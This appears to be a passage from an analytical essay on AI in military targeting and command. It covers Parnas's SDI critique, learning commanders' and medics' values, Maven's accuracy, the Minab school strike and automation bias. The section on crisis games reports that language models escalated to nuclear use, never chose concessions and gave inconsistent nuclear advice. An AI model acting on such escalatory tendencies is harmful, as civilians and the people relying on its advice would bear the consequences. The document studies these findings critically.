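The computer scientist David Parnas raised a different problem in 1985, when he resigned from a panel advising the Pentagon on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative. The Reagan administration planned the initiative as a computer-controlled shield against nuclear missiles. With his resignation, Parnas sent the panel's sponsors a set of essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), and stressed that his conclusions did not depend on his politics.

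Lindsay sets out the argument in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. To separate warheads from decoys, programmers must assume something about how each will look to the sensors. The enemy knows this and can change its weapons on the day of battle. No test can reproduce that day, so the first realistic trial would be the war. Military software normally becomes reliable because people fix it while using it, and Parnas recalled debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. But he expected a nuclear missile attack to last 30 to 90 minutes, which is too short to fix anything. A mathematical proof that the program was correct wouldn't help either, because it would only show that the program met its requirements, and nobody could say what those were.

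John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, disagreed. In a letter that July, McCarthy (1985) wrote that scientists who said nobody could make such software reliable were "speaking beyond their competence". In *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (1985), he added that no principle of computer science rules out writing and debugging a program for any particular task. That is true, but it doesn't answer Parnas's claim that nobody could debug this program before they needed it.

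Machine learning removes one part of the problem. Engineers no longer have to write rules describing a decoy, because a program can learn to tell decoys from warheads using recordings of both. Language models can work from plainly worded orders instead of exact rules. Parnas's argument also applies less strongly to an air campaign that lasts months than to a nuclear exchange, because engineers have time to retrain a system after it fails.

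The recordings still come from tests and past wars, though, and an enemy can still do something new. Engineers no longer write every rule, but they still have to specify an aim by choosing what counts as an error in training, including how much worse it is to shoot at an airliner than to miss a warhead. The aim is fairly easy to agree on in missile defence, since nearly everyone on the defending side wants the warheads stopped. The difficulties Parnas raised were mostly about facts, and a campaign against a country's factories or leaders adds disputes about aims.

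### Inferring values from choices

A program doesn't need a commander to state her values if it can infer them from what she does. One common method assumes that she usually picks the option she values more, but sometimes slips. The chance that she picks option a over option b is then

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(a) − u(b)))).

Here u is her hidden utility function and β measures how consistently she follows it. If she values the two options equally, she has a 50 percent chance of choosing each. As the gap in utility grows, her chance of choosing the option she values more approaches 100 percent. The program searches for the u that makes her recorded choices most likely.

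Suppose u has the form V − wD, as in the table above, and the program has to find w. The commander picks plan C over plan A, which suggests w is above 6. She then picks a plan worth 90 with three expected deaths over one worth 50 with none, which suggests w is below about 13. A few dozen such choices could narrow the range a good deal, even if she made some of them carelessly.

This method turns a commander's judgment into another thing to predict. Engineers can train a program to predict which plan she would choose and score it against the plan she picks, even though nobody can check whether a civilian's life is worth 10 points. Officers show their values whenever they choose, so defenders of human judgment can't reply that those values are too mysterious to learn.

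But her choices also reflect what she believes. Suppose the screen shows a 95 percent chance that a site is military and she holds fire. If she trusts that figure, she must think a mistaken strike is more than 19 times as bad as a correct one is good. If she privately puts the chance at 85 percent, she need only think it more than about 5.7 times as bad. A program built on the wrong assumption that she trusts the screen will overestimate her caution, and it might hold fire on well-confirmed sites that she would have struck. To separate the two explanations, somebody has to record her own estimate alongside her choice.

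### Teaching software a medic's priorities

The most direct military research on learning values concerns medicine. DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced In the Moment, a programme that measures how closely algorithms match trusted people in situations with no agreed right answer. It began with battlefield triage, deciding which casualties to treat first. Turek (2024), the programme's manager, uses "trust" to mean a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to a system.

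The researchers first turned values into scales. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents triage scenarios that measure six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert, meaning how far a patient's own conduct should count. Each possible answer has a label such as "high" or "low" on an attribute, and the model has to choose the answer whose label matches the setting it receives.

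*ALIGN* (2025) demonstrates the result with a wounded thief and a wounded person who tried to stop him. With no setting, the system treated the thief first because his injuries were worse. When moral desert was set to high, it treated the other patient first. Software can act on different values, but a faithful copy of someone's values may still be unacceptable. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide which wounded soldier is treated first, so a military medic could not lawfully put the other patient first on the basis of moral desert.

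Later experiments tested whether people would trust a system that shared their priorities. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 US military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers used each person's choices to measure four attributes:

- how much weight the person gave to a patient's moral responsibility for the situation
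- how strongly the person favoured members of their own unit
- how far the person put their own safety first
- whether the person preferred to search for more casualties or stay with current ones

They then showed each participant decisions by an AI matched to that person's values, a mismatched AI and an unadjusted one. When participants had to delegate to either the matched or the unadjusted AI, they chose the matched one 85 percent of the time. But alignment was only weakly correlated with their trust ratings (about 0.22), accounting for about 5 percent of the variation. The measured attributes also predicted how people treated and evacuated casualties in a more open virtual-reality exercise, so they weren't merely a product of the questionnaire.

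Britain ran similar trials in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, by the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, says organisers told participants only afterwards that the "medic" they had judged was an AI. Withholding this information separates the effect of shared values from the effect of people's feelings about machines. Dstl had no findings to report when it described the trials in March 2026.

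These results are a success for learning values, at least on a few scales and in one kind of decision. They don't show that the matched AI made better decisions, since people may trust anyone who agrees with them. Triage is also far more repetitive than most command decisions, and medics share the basic aim of saving lives. According to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), the programme's second phase moves to cybersecurity, where defenders must balance keeping data secret against keeping systems running. Neither triage nor cybersecurity requires a commander to decide how many civilian deaths a military gain is worth.

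### Language models in crisis games

A general-purpose language model makes choices even when nobody has given it a particular commander's values. In early crisis-game research, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models tested escalated in hard-to-predict ways and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

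In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield targets, in 20 of the 21 games, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the game's random accidents twice escalated a severe move by GPT-5.2 to that level.

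No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents reduced their escalation after only 25 percent of nuclear moves.

Deadlines changed the results sharply. Payne scored each action on a scale where 450 means tactical nuclear use and 1,000 means all-out nuclear war.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's wins | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2's wins | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
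| Gemini's wins | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's median peak escalation | 175 | 900 |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. An army that had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it was restrained. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so Payne can't completely separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other features of those scenarios. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) also points out that the scenarios were extreme and that Payne didn't use the companies' best models.

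A larger set of simpler games supports the finding about deadlines. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) ran 320 games with four models. War broke out in 65 percent of the basic games, and in every game where the players knew play would end after exactly 10 rounds. Game theorists would expect this, because nobody has future cooperation to lose in the last round, which weakens the reason to cooperate earlier too. Letting the players communicate cut the share of games with war to 42.5 percent.

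The goal a designer gives a model may matter even more. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute and let the AI players choose their own goals. The players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. Other researchers blame training texts full of coercive strategy, and League and Dawson ran each version too few times to decide between the explanations. They also let players write their own moves, whereas Payne offered a menu, and they don't know which difference between the studies mattered. If they are right about objectives, much of the aggression in such games comes from the people who write the instructions.

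Models may also lack steady values for anyone to rely on. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for advice in 151 scenarios, which they varied and repeated to collect about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation:

- Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Actual use stayed below 2 percent for every model.
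- All five answers to an identical question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others.
- Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and about 10 percent when they advised the United States.

The last difference may partly reflect real policy, since states have different nuclear doctrines. The inconsistency is harder to excuse, because a staff could get a different recommendation by asking again. But consistency alone wouldn't make a model safe, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

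Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, partly because experts disagree so much that a fair comparison would need a wide range of people. Their results therefore don't show that officials would be calmer or more consistent. Payne's games have no human players either. These studies are good evidence that an untuned model shouldn't supply a government's values in a nuclear crisis, but weak evidence that a model couldn't learn a particular leader's values, because none of the researchers tried to teach a model those values.

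### Whose values, and on whose authority

Disagreement among experts is a problem for any system that learns from them. Turek, according to Army Technology, defines difficult triage decisions as those on which trusted decision-makers disagree. Averaging their views still favors one expert over another in particular cases. Suppose one commander strikes at 90 percent certainty and another at 99. A system that averages the two thresholds strikes at 94.5 percent, so it would spare a site at 92 percent, as the cautious commander would, and strike one at 95, as the bolder commander would. The In the Moment program avoids this by matching one person at a time, which is more coherent, but someone still has to choose that person.

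A commander's values also change with circumstances. Early in a war, she may count a mistaken strike as 9 times as bad as a correct one is good, and so strike when the chance of being right is at least 90 percent. During truce talks, the same mistake could prolong the war, so she might raise the ratio to 49 and require 98 percent. Software trained on her first month of decisions would still use 90. Engineers can add truce talks to the data as a variable, and the software will adapt if the data include enough decisions made during such talks. The data can't show how she would respond to events she has never faced. She may not know herself, but she can think about it, ask for advice and change her mind before acting.

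A machine that imitated a general perfectly would still lack the general's authority, just as an aide who can predict all of the general's orders has no right to sign them. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, would build legal and ethical limits into a model's objectives but insists that people remain responsible for its actions. This objection about authority restricts who may decide more than what machines may do. A commander can authorise software to act on values she has approved, as she authorises subordinates to act on her orders. DeWees and colleagues accept that arrangement as long as each trade-off can be traced to an identifiable person. The arrangement becomes doubtful when a program infers her values from old decisions and she never reviews the result, because she can't approve trade-offs she hasn't seen.

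Someone must also choose whom the AI should imitate. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) asks what makes a person trustworthy enough for this role, and measuring agreement cannot answer that question. If each medic gets an AI with that medic's own priorities, a casualty's chances will depend on who is on duty, but if the army wants one standard, it has to overrule some of its experienced medics. Governments and allies may also dispute the choice when the decisions are about killing. A machine could predict which officer a defence minister would pick, but that would only copy the minister's values, and someone would still have to decide that those values should count.

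## How well prediction works on wartime data

An army that has settled whose values to apply still needs accurate facts. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect good data to stay scarce in much of war, and their table of military tasks depends on that assumption. People who want more automation tend to think engineers can fix bad data. Each side is partly right, because "bad data" covers several problems. Records go out of date. Battlefields differ from the places where engineers collected their training examples. Enemies hide their forces, build decoys and may tamper with records. An army may also fail to check what its strikes hit, and then repeat its mistakes. Better software and more staff can help a lot with old records and unchecked strikes, but much less with an enemy who keeps adapting.

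### Accuracy figures for Maven

The best-known figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 percent. The earliest models were less than 30 percent accurate in new terrain, and at times less than 10 percent, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026).

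No newer overall figure appears to have become public by early December 2026. The old figures are for software that predates most of Maven's expansion, so they are a poor guide to how Maven performed in Iran.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a program makes. In a hypothetical set of 100 candidate sites, 80 are military and 20 are civilian. Program A flags 40 of the military sites and none of the civilian ones. Program B flags 60 of the military sites and all 20 civilian ones. Both classify 60 of the 100 sites correctly. But all the sites A flags are military, compared with 75 percent of those B flags, which is worse than the 80 percent expected from picking sites at random.

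Commanders also need to know whether they can trust the confidence a program reports. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental targeting program that was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence. Simpson blamed the training data. Such overconfidence can lead to large losses, as with the officials in Friedman's survey. If only a quarter of the detections were real targets, the bolder commander from the earlier examples would lose an average of 6.5B per strike by acting on the reported 90 percent. If the program had reported 25 percent, the commander would have held fire and avoided that loss.

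A system can correctly detect a vehicle without identifying whether the people in it are combatants. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), describes a 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and his two friends, who both died, were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Even if his account is true, a test of object recognition would have counted the detection as a success, because the vehicle was there.

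### New conditions and hidden enemies

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) explains why software that works in one setting may fail in another. A program that learned to find flooded buildings in aerial pictures of Houston may not find them in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Forecasts of shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Researchers call such a change a context shift or distribution shift.

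An army can correct for a context shift by collecting local examples and retraining the model. Maven's first models, for instance, were trained on thousands of hours of drone footage of Somalia. But retraining takes time, and operators may not notice that accuracy has dropped. Probasco and colleagues therefore want commanders to set conditions for using a system and to restrict or withdraw it when those conditions no longer hold, much as they adjust rules of engagement. They also want units to log how each system performs and share the results with specialists.

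Camouflage is harder to deal with because the enemy creates it on purpose. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company whose semi-autonomous drones fly on the front line. He told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets "because they are all still camouflaged". This is a developer's estimate rather than a test result, but he has no obvious reason to understate his own product's performance. He expects automatic targeting to do better in large offensives, when forces are in the open. Iran's fixed military sites are also much less concealed than most Ukrainian or Russian positions.

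Camouflage makes software miss real targets, while decoys make it report false ones. Suppose a program detects 90 percent of real launchers and mistakes 60 percent of decoys for launchers. With 100 launchers and no decoys, everything it flags is real. If the enemy adds 200 decoys, the program flags 90 launchers and 120 decoys, so only 43 percent of its list is real. The program still distinguishes launchers from decoys as well as it did before, but more of the objects it examines are now decoys. Retraining on captured decoys helps only until the enemy builds different ones, a problem Parnas warned about in missile defence.

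An enemy might also attack the stored data by feeding false reports to informants, posting doctored photographs, or breaking into a database and changing a label. Better image recognition wouldn't help, since a clear image can still have a false label. Probasco and colleagues warn that deception can skew the data a system uses. No successful attack of this kind on Maven appears to be public, so the size of the risk is hard to judge. The obvious defence is to record where each entry came from and to require a second, independent source.

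Forecasts of what people will do are further limited by the small number of past cases. Meteorologists have vast records of past weather and understand the physics, yet they can predict it reliably only about a week ahead. Anyone forecasting uprisings has a few hundred past cases at most. Enemies also hide their rarest and most valuable weapons, which leaves few examples of what a commander most wants to find. Probasco and colleagues cite research which found that few models of battle, other than those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

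Some uncertainty would remain even with complete records. A million tosses can show that a coin is fair, but not how it will land next. Probasco and colleagues suggest replacing "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" on the screen with a statement that unrest followed in 90 percent of past cases with the same warning signs. A commander could then ask how many cases there were and whether they resembled hers.

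The worst known targeting error of the Iran war involved a building that had stood for years, clearly visible to satellites, so these problems don't explain it.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign, two Tomahawk missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. In it, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry describe a series of small, preventable failures. Nearly all the evidence about causes comes from unnamed officials like these, so the details may change if the Pentagon publishes its report.

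US records listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which it had once been. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the naval base in one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

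An American intelligence analyst wrote a remark about the changes in 2019. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that the analyst recorded the remark in a digital tool with no link to the official targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the building's entry. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained in a letter to Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

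Targeting staff reportedly used imagery that was about seven years old. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds that this imagery did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 commercial image, which already showed the playground. Either the military's imagery was older than reported, or the people who looked at it saw what they expected to see based on the database.

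The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in changes by hand. The Government Accountability Office called it "unable to meet current needs" in 2020. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and under Pentagon doctrine revised in April 2026, MIDB is still the authoritative source. Other countries' entries have been just as old, and updating them has taken many people and a long time. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts to update it. In 2017, the military began updating its records on several thousand North Korean targets, and the critical ones alone took more than a year.

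Planners for the Iran war had days to assess more than 1,000 targets. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening strike that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and The New Indian Express reports that the collapse of diplomatic talks shortened the preparations further. In earlier wars, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes.

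The system the planners used to develop targets also displayed warnings that some of the data was years old and needed rechecking. Adding a site with such data to the strike list required a senior officer's approval, according to Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek account of CNN's reporting. Senior commanders gave that approval. Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a later CNN report, that they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

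That approval was a judgment in the economists' sense, because the commanders accepted a greater chance of error in return for more targets on the first day. Speed had some value, since a strike on the Guard's navy would be more effective before its boats dispersed. But the building could not move, and leaving one doubtful site off a list of more than 1,000 would have weakened the opening attack very little.

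Several later checks could have caught the mistake. An optional procedure called target vetting checks the intelligence behind a target, including any new imagery. One former senior official called skipping it on the opening day of a campaign "unthinkable." Central Command, which ran the war, reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams examined the Minab site, though their review was not mandatory and might not have found the error.

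Intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders all handled the target, and investigators found that confidence in its military status stayed high throughout. Reviews by several people are not independent checks if they all rely on the same wrong entry.

Counts of the dead differ:

| Source | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Los Angeles Times, June | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
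| Iranian state media, cited by Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| UN and Iranian officials, cited by Military Times | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
| Arms Control Association | More than 170 | Most of the dead |

The number 168 appears both as a total and as a count of children, so some accounts may have confused the two.

### How far AI was to blame

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blames the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Former military officials told him that the compound was probably a deliberate target, meaning one that staff had chosen in advance from a list compiled over decades. At that time, he writes, AI mainly helped the military find unknown or moving targets. He argues that software would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can compare far more images and documents than people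 can. Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge, also thought the strike almost certainly used coordinates that someone had supplied.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, also puts much of the blame on people. He said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He called targeting a dying profession that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that in 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

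The officials who spoke to Bloomberg gave AI a larger role. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old label, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Some people at Central Command relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to expect capabilities that aren't in the contract.

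Officials may prefer to blame a contractor, and Palantir has a product to defend, but the two accounts are compatible. People created the false record, and it would have been in the database without Maven. No public evidence shows that an AI system independently chose the school. AI could still have contributed if commanders would not have attempted more than 1,000 strikes in a day without it, or if analysts checked less closely because they believed the software was checking for them. The evidence that analysts believed this is a few anonymous accounts, while several reports and the satellite images indicate that the record was out of date.

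Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, identifies another cause that doesn't depend on software. She distinguishes forces responding to an attack, which have no time to plan, from forces that hurry through planned targets in a war they chose to start. The administration set the short timetable, and Maven made it feasible.

### Strikes that nobody checks

An army can learn from a mistake only if it knows it made one. After a strike, the US military normally carries out a battle damage assessment in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the mission.

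A force that checks only whether its weapons hit their aim points can miss the kind of mistake made at Minab. Suppose it strikes 1,000 sites, 27 of them civilian, and every missile lands where its crew aimed it. Its records will show a 100 percent success rate, and engineers who later train software on those records will give the software 27 civilian buildings as examples of good targets.

The first two stages at Minab were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. Yet commanders had not ordered the third stage by early July, according to Cohen. Central Command restricted the results of its interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders who were still bombing Iran could have used them. A US official replied that the separate internal investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run at the same time. One of Cohen's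 sources disputed this.

The same sources suggest a political motive. In 2025 a third-stage assessment of US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" them. The White House and Hegseth were furious, and the agency's director later lost his job. If nobody ordered a full review in 2026 because leaders did not want unwelcome findings, better sensors would not have helped.

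The public has learned little from official sources. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that investigators had preliminarily found the US responsible, and The Washington Post (2026) confirmed it the same day. The investigating officer submitted a report in April. The Pentagon had still not acknowledged any preliminary findings in June, according to Reuters' *Trump says 'nobody' attacked Iran girls' school 'on purpose'* (2026). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

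In September, UN investigators published their conclusion that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. They said that this failure went beyond negligence and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment.

### Somalia before and after Maven

One accident can't show whether AI makes strikes more or less accurate in general. The Airwars investigation of November 2026 looks for a pattern in Somalia, where US forces began using Maven's computer vision in December 2017. Airwars has recorded alleged US strikes there since 2007 from outside sources. Shabibi compares its records for the two years before Maven arrived with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the results, from which the deaths per strike follow:

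| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, or 35 more than before. The other 19 extra deaths reflect more deaths per strike. That increase is less certain because it depends on small numbers. Chance alone could easily produce the difference between one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) and one in five of 153 (about 31).

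Other changes came at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rule that strikes there required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and it used more private contractors.

A looser rule alone could explain the whole pattern. Like lowering the cut-off score in the earlier example, loosening the rule leads to more strikes and a larger share of mistakes, even if the information is as good as before. Software that finds more candidates could produce the same pattern. The Airwars figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations, and the investigation acknowledges that other factors contributed.

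A better test would compare strikes with and without AI support under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't run this test. The strikes of February 2024 on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria are among the few exceptions. Airwars reports that Central Command's technology chief said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026) names a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, as the first civilian killed in strikes that the United States acknowledged carrying out with AI's help, but one known death isn't enough to calculate an error rate.

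The study undercuts claims that AI has already made war safer for civilians. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept, the investigation's joint publishers, that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. His data don't show that it increased harm either, and they cover models much older than those in use in 2026.

### What automatic cross-checks could repair

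Software could have caught the Minab error without any great advance. Albergotti points out that a web search might have been enough, since Reuters found the school even in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public sources such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person. In late June, the Pentagon introduced a similar project that uses AI agents. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers.

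An invented example shows why an automatic check is promising. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 sites on a list have become civilian. The check flags 16 of them and wrongly flags 49 (5 percent) of the 980 military sites. At two hours per site, examining the 65 flagged sites would take 130 hours of work, which 11 people could finish in one 12-hour day. Examining the whole list would take 2,000 hours.

The four civilian sites that the check missed would probably be places with little public record, such as a clinic in a private house or an office block that refugees had recently moved into. Such checks should therefore work best in countries with detailed maps and active websites, and worst in places like rural Somalia. The checks would also give the enemy a reason to register barracks as schools. Hundreds of false listings could produce more flags than analysts can review, or lead commanders to ignore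 the flags.

Linking the databases would be at least as useful as a web search, because the government already had the analyst's 2019 remark. Linking them would mostly require money and management, and the long delay to MARS suggests that neither is easy to supply.

A cross-check also produces only a warning, and commanders at Minab overrode the warning they had. A more specific one might have been more effective. A message that the data is old applies to many sites, so it gives little reason to doubt any one of them. A link to the school's own website would have been much harder to dismiss.

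Whether a flag changes the decision still depends on the commander's values. In the example, 49 of the 65 flagged sites, or 75 percent, are military. The bolder commander, who requires a 90 percent chance that a site is military, would hold fire until analysts had looked. If this commander also counted each missed target as a loss of 5B, the threshold would fall to 9/(1 + 5 + 9), or 60 percent. If there were then no time for analysts to look, the commander would strike all 65 sites, including the 16 civilian ones that the software had correctly flagged.

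## What people do with a machine's recommendation

According to officials familiar with the Minab inquiry, some staff at Central Command relied on Maven too heavily because they expected it to flag stale intelligence. Researchers call this automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice too often. Critics who say human judgment survives in name only usually expect automation bias to be the bigger problem.

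Experiments with soldiers and cadets give these critics little support. Participants rarely abandoned a correct answer because a machine disagreed, and Israeli personnel trusted software less than they trusted human analysts. But the experiments were much easier than work in a targeting cell, and most of them tested how people weigh evidence, not how they apply their values.

### How much distrust is too much

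On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites this as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and reached their own, incorrect conclusion.

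The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, although crew members had reported that it was descending. The case shows that accurate software can fail to prevent a disaster, but it is less clear that aversion to the software was the reason, because a sailor can misread a display under stress without distrusting it.

The right amount of distrust also depends on values. Suppose a reviewer can reject sites that software has flagged. Rejecting a civilian site avoids a loss of C, while rejecting a military site gives up a gain of B. The bolder commander from the earlier examples sets C at 9B, so catching one civilian site is worth losing up to nine valid targets. For the more cautious commander, it is worth losing up to 99. A reviewer who rejects 20 valid targets for every civilian site she catches is therefore too distrustful for the bolder commander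 but not for the cautious one. An experiment that only counts right and wrong answers treats both errors as equally bad, so it can't show which commander she would suit.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden. In each round, a cadet gave an answer and then usually received a recommendation, which could be wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst. The cadet could then change the answer.

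The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. They had done the same task in 2022 as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. The main analysis covers only the five easier rounds, because in the harder ones a hidden feature could make the advice impossible to check.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
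| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed a right answer to match wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| The same error, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The two error rates for each group differ because they are shares of different totals. The 3.9 percent is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and couldn't mislead anyone. The 8.3 percent covers only rounds with wrong advice, and it comes from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. About half the advice was wrong, so the second rate is about twice the first. The higher figures are the better guide to how people respond to a machine's mistakes. By either measure, cadets made the error less than half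 as often as the public.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less informative. If roughly half of the cadets' 516 rounds had correct advice, 229 rejections would mean that they turned down correct advice more than 80 percent of the time, which is hard to believe of people who were mostly right without help. More likely, the count includes everyone who kept their first answer, even those who already agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but 236 cadets would have had about 516 easier rounds with AI advice in total. They also acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. Their conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias is therefore doubtful.

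### Why the cadets did better

Military training may explain the cadets' lower error rate, but the experiment can't establish that. The public sample took the test three years earlier, before many people had much experience with AI chatbots. The cadets were also 72 percent male, compared with 43 percent of the public sample, and West Point had selected them for admission, so they may have differed from the public even before their training.

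The two groups also differed in skill. The public scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, and a person who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The gap between the groups remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation.

Knowledge of AI may also affect how much people rely on it. In the nine-country survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, while those with more knowledge relied on it more sensibly. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. If the pattern holds for military software, the risk of over-reliance on Maven is high now, because many of its users are new.

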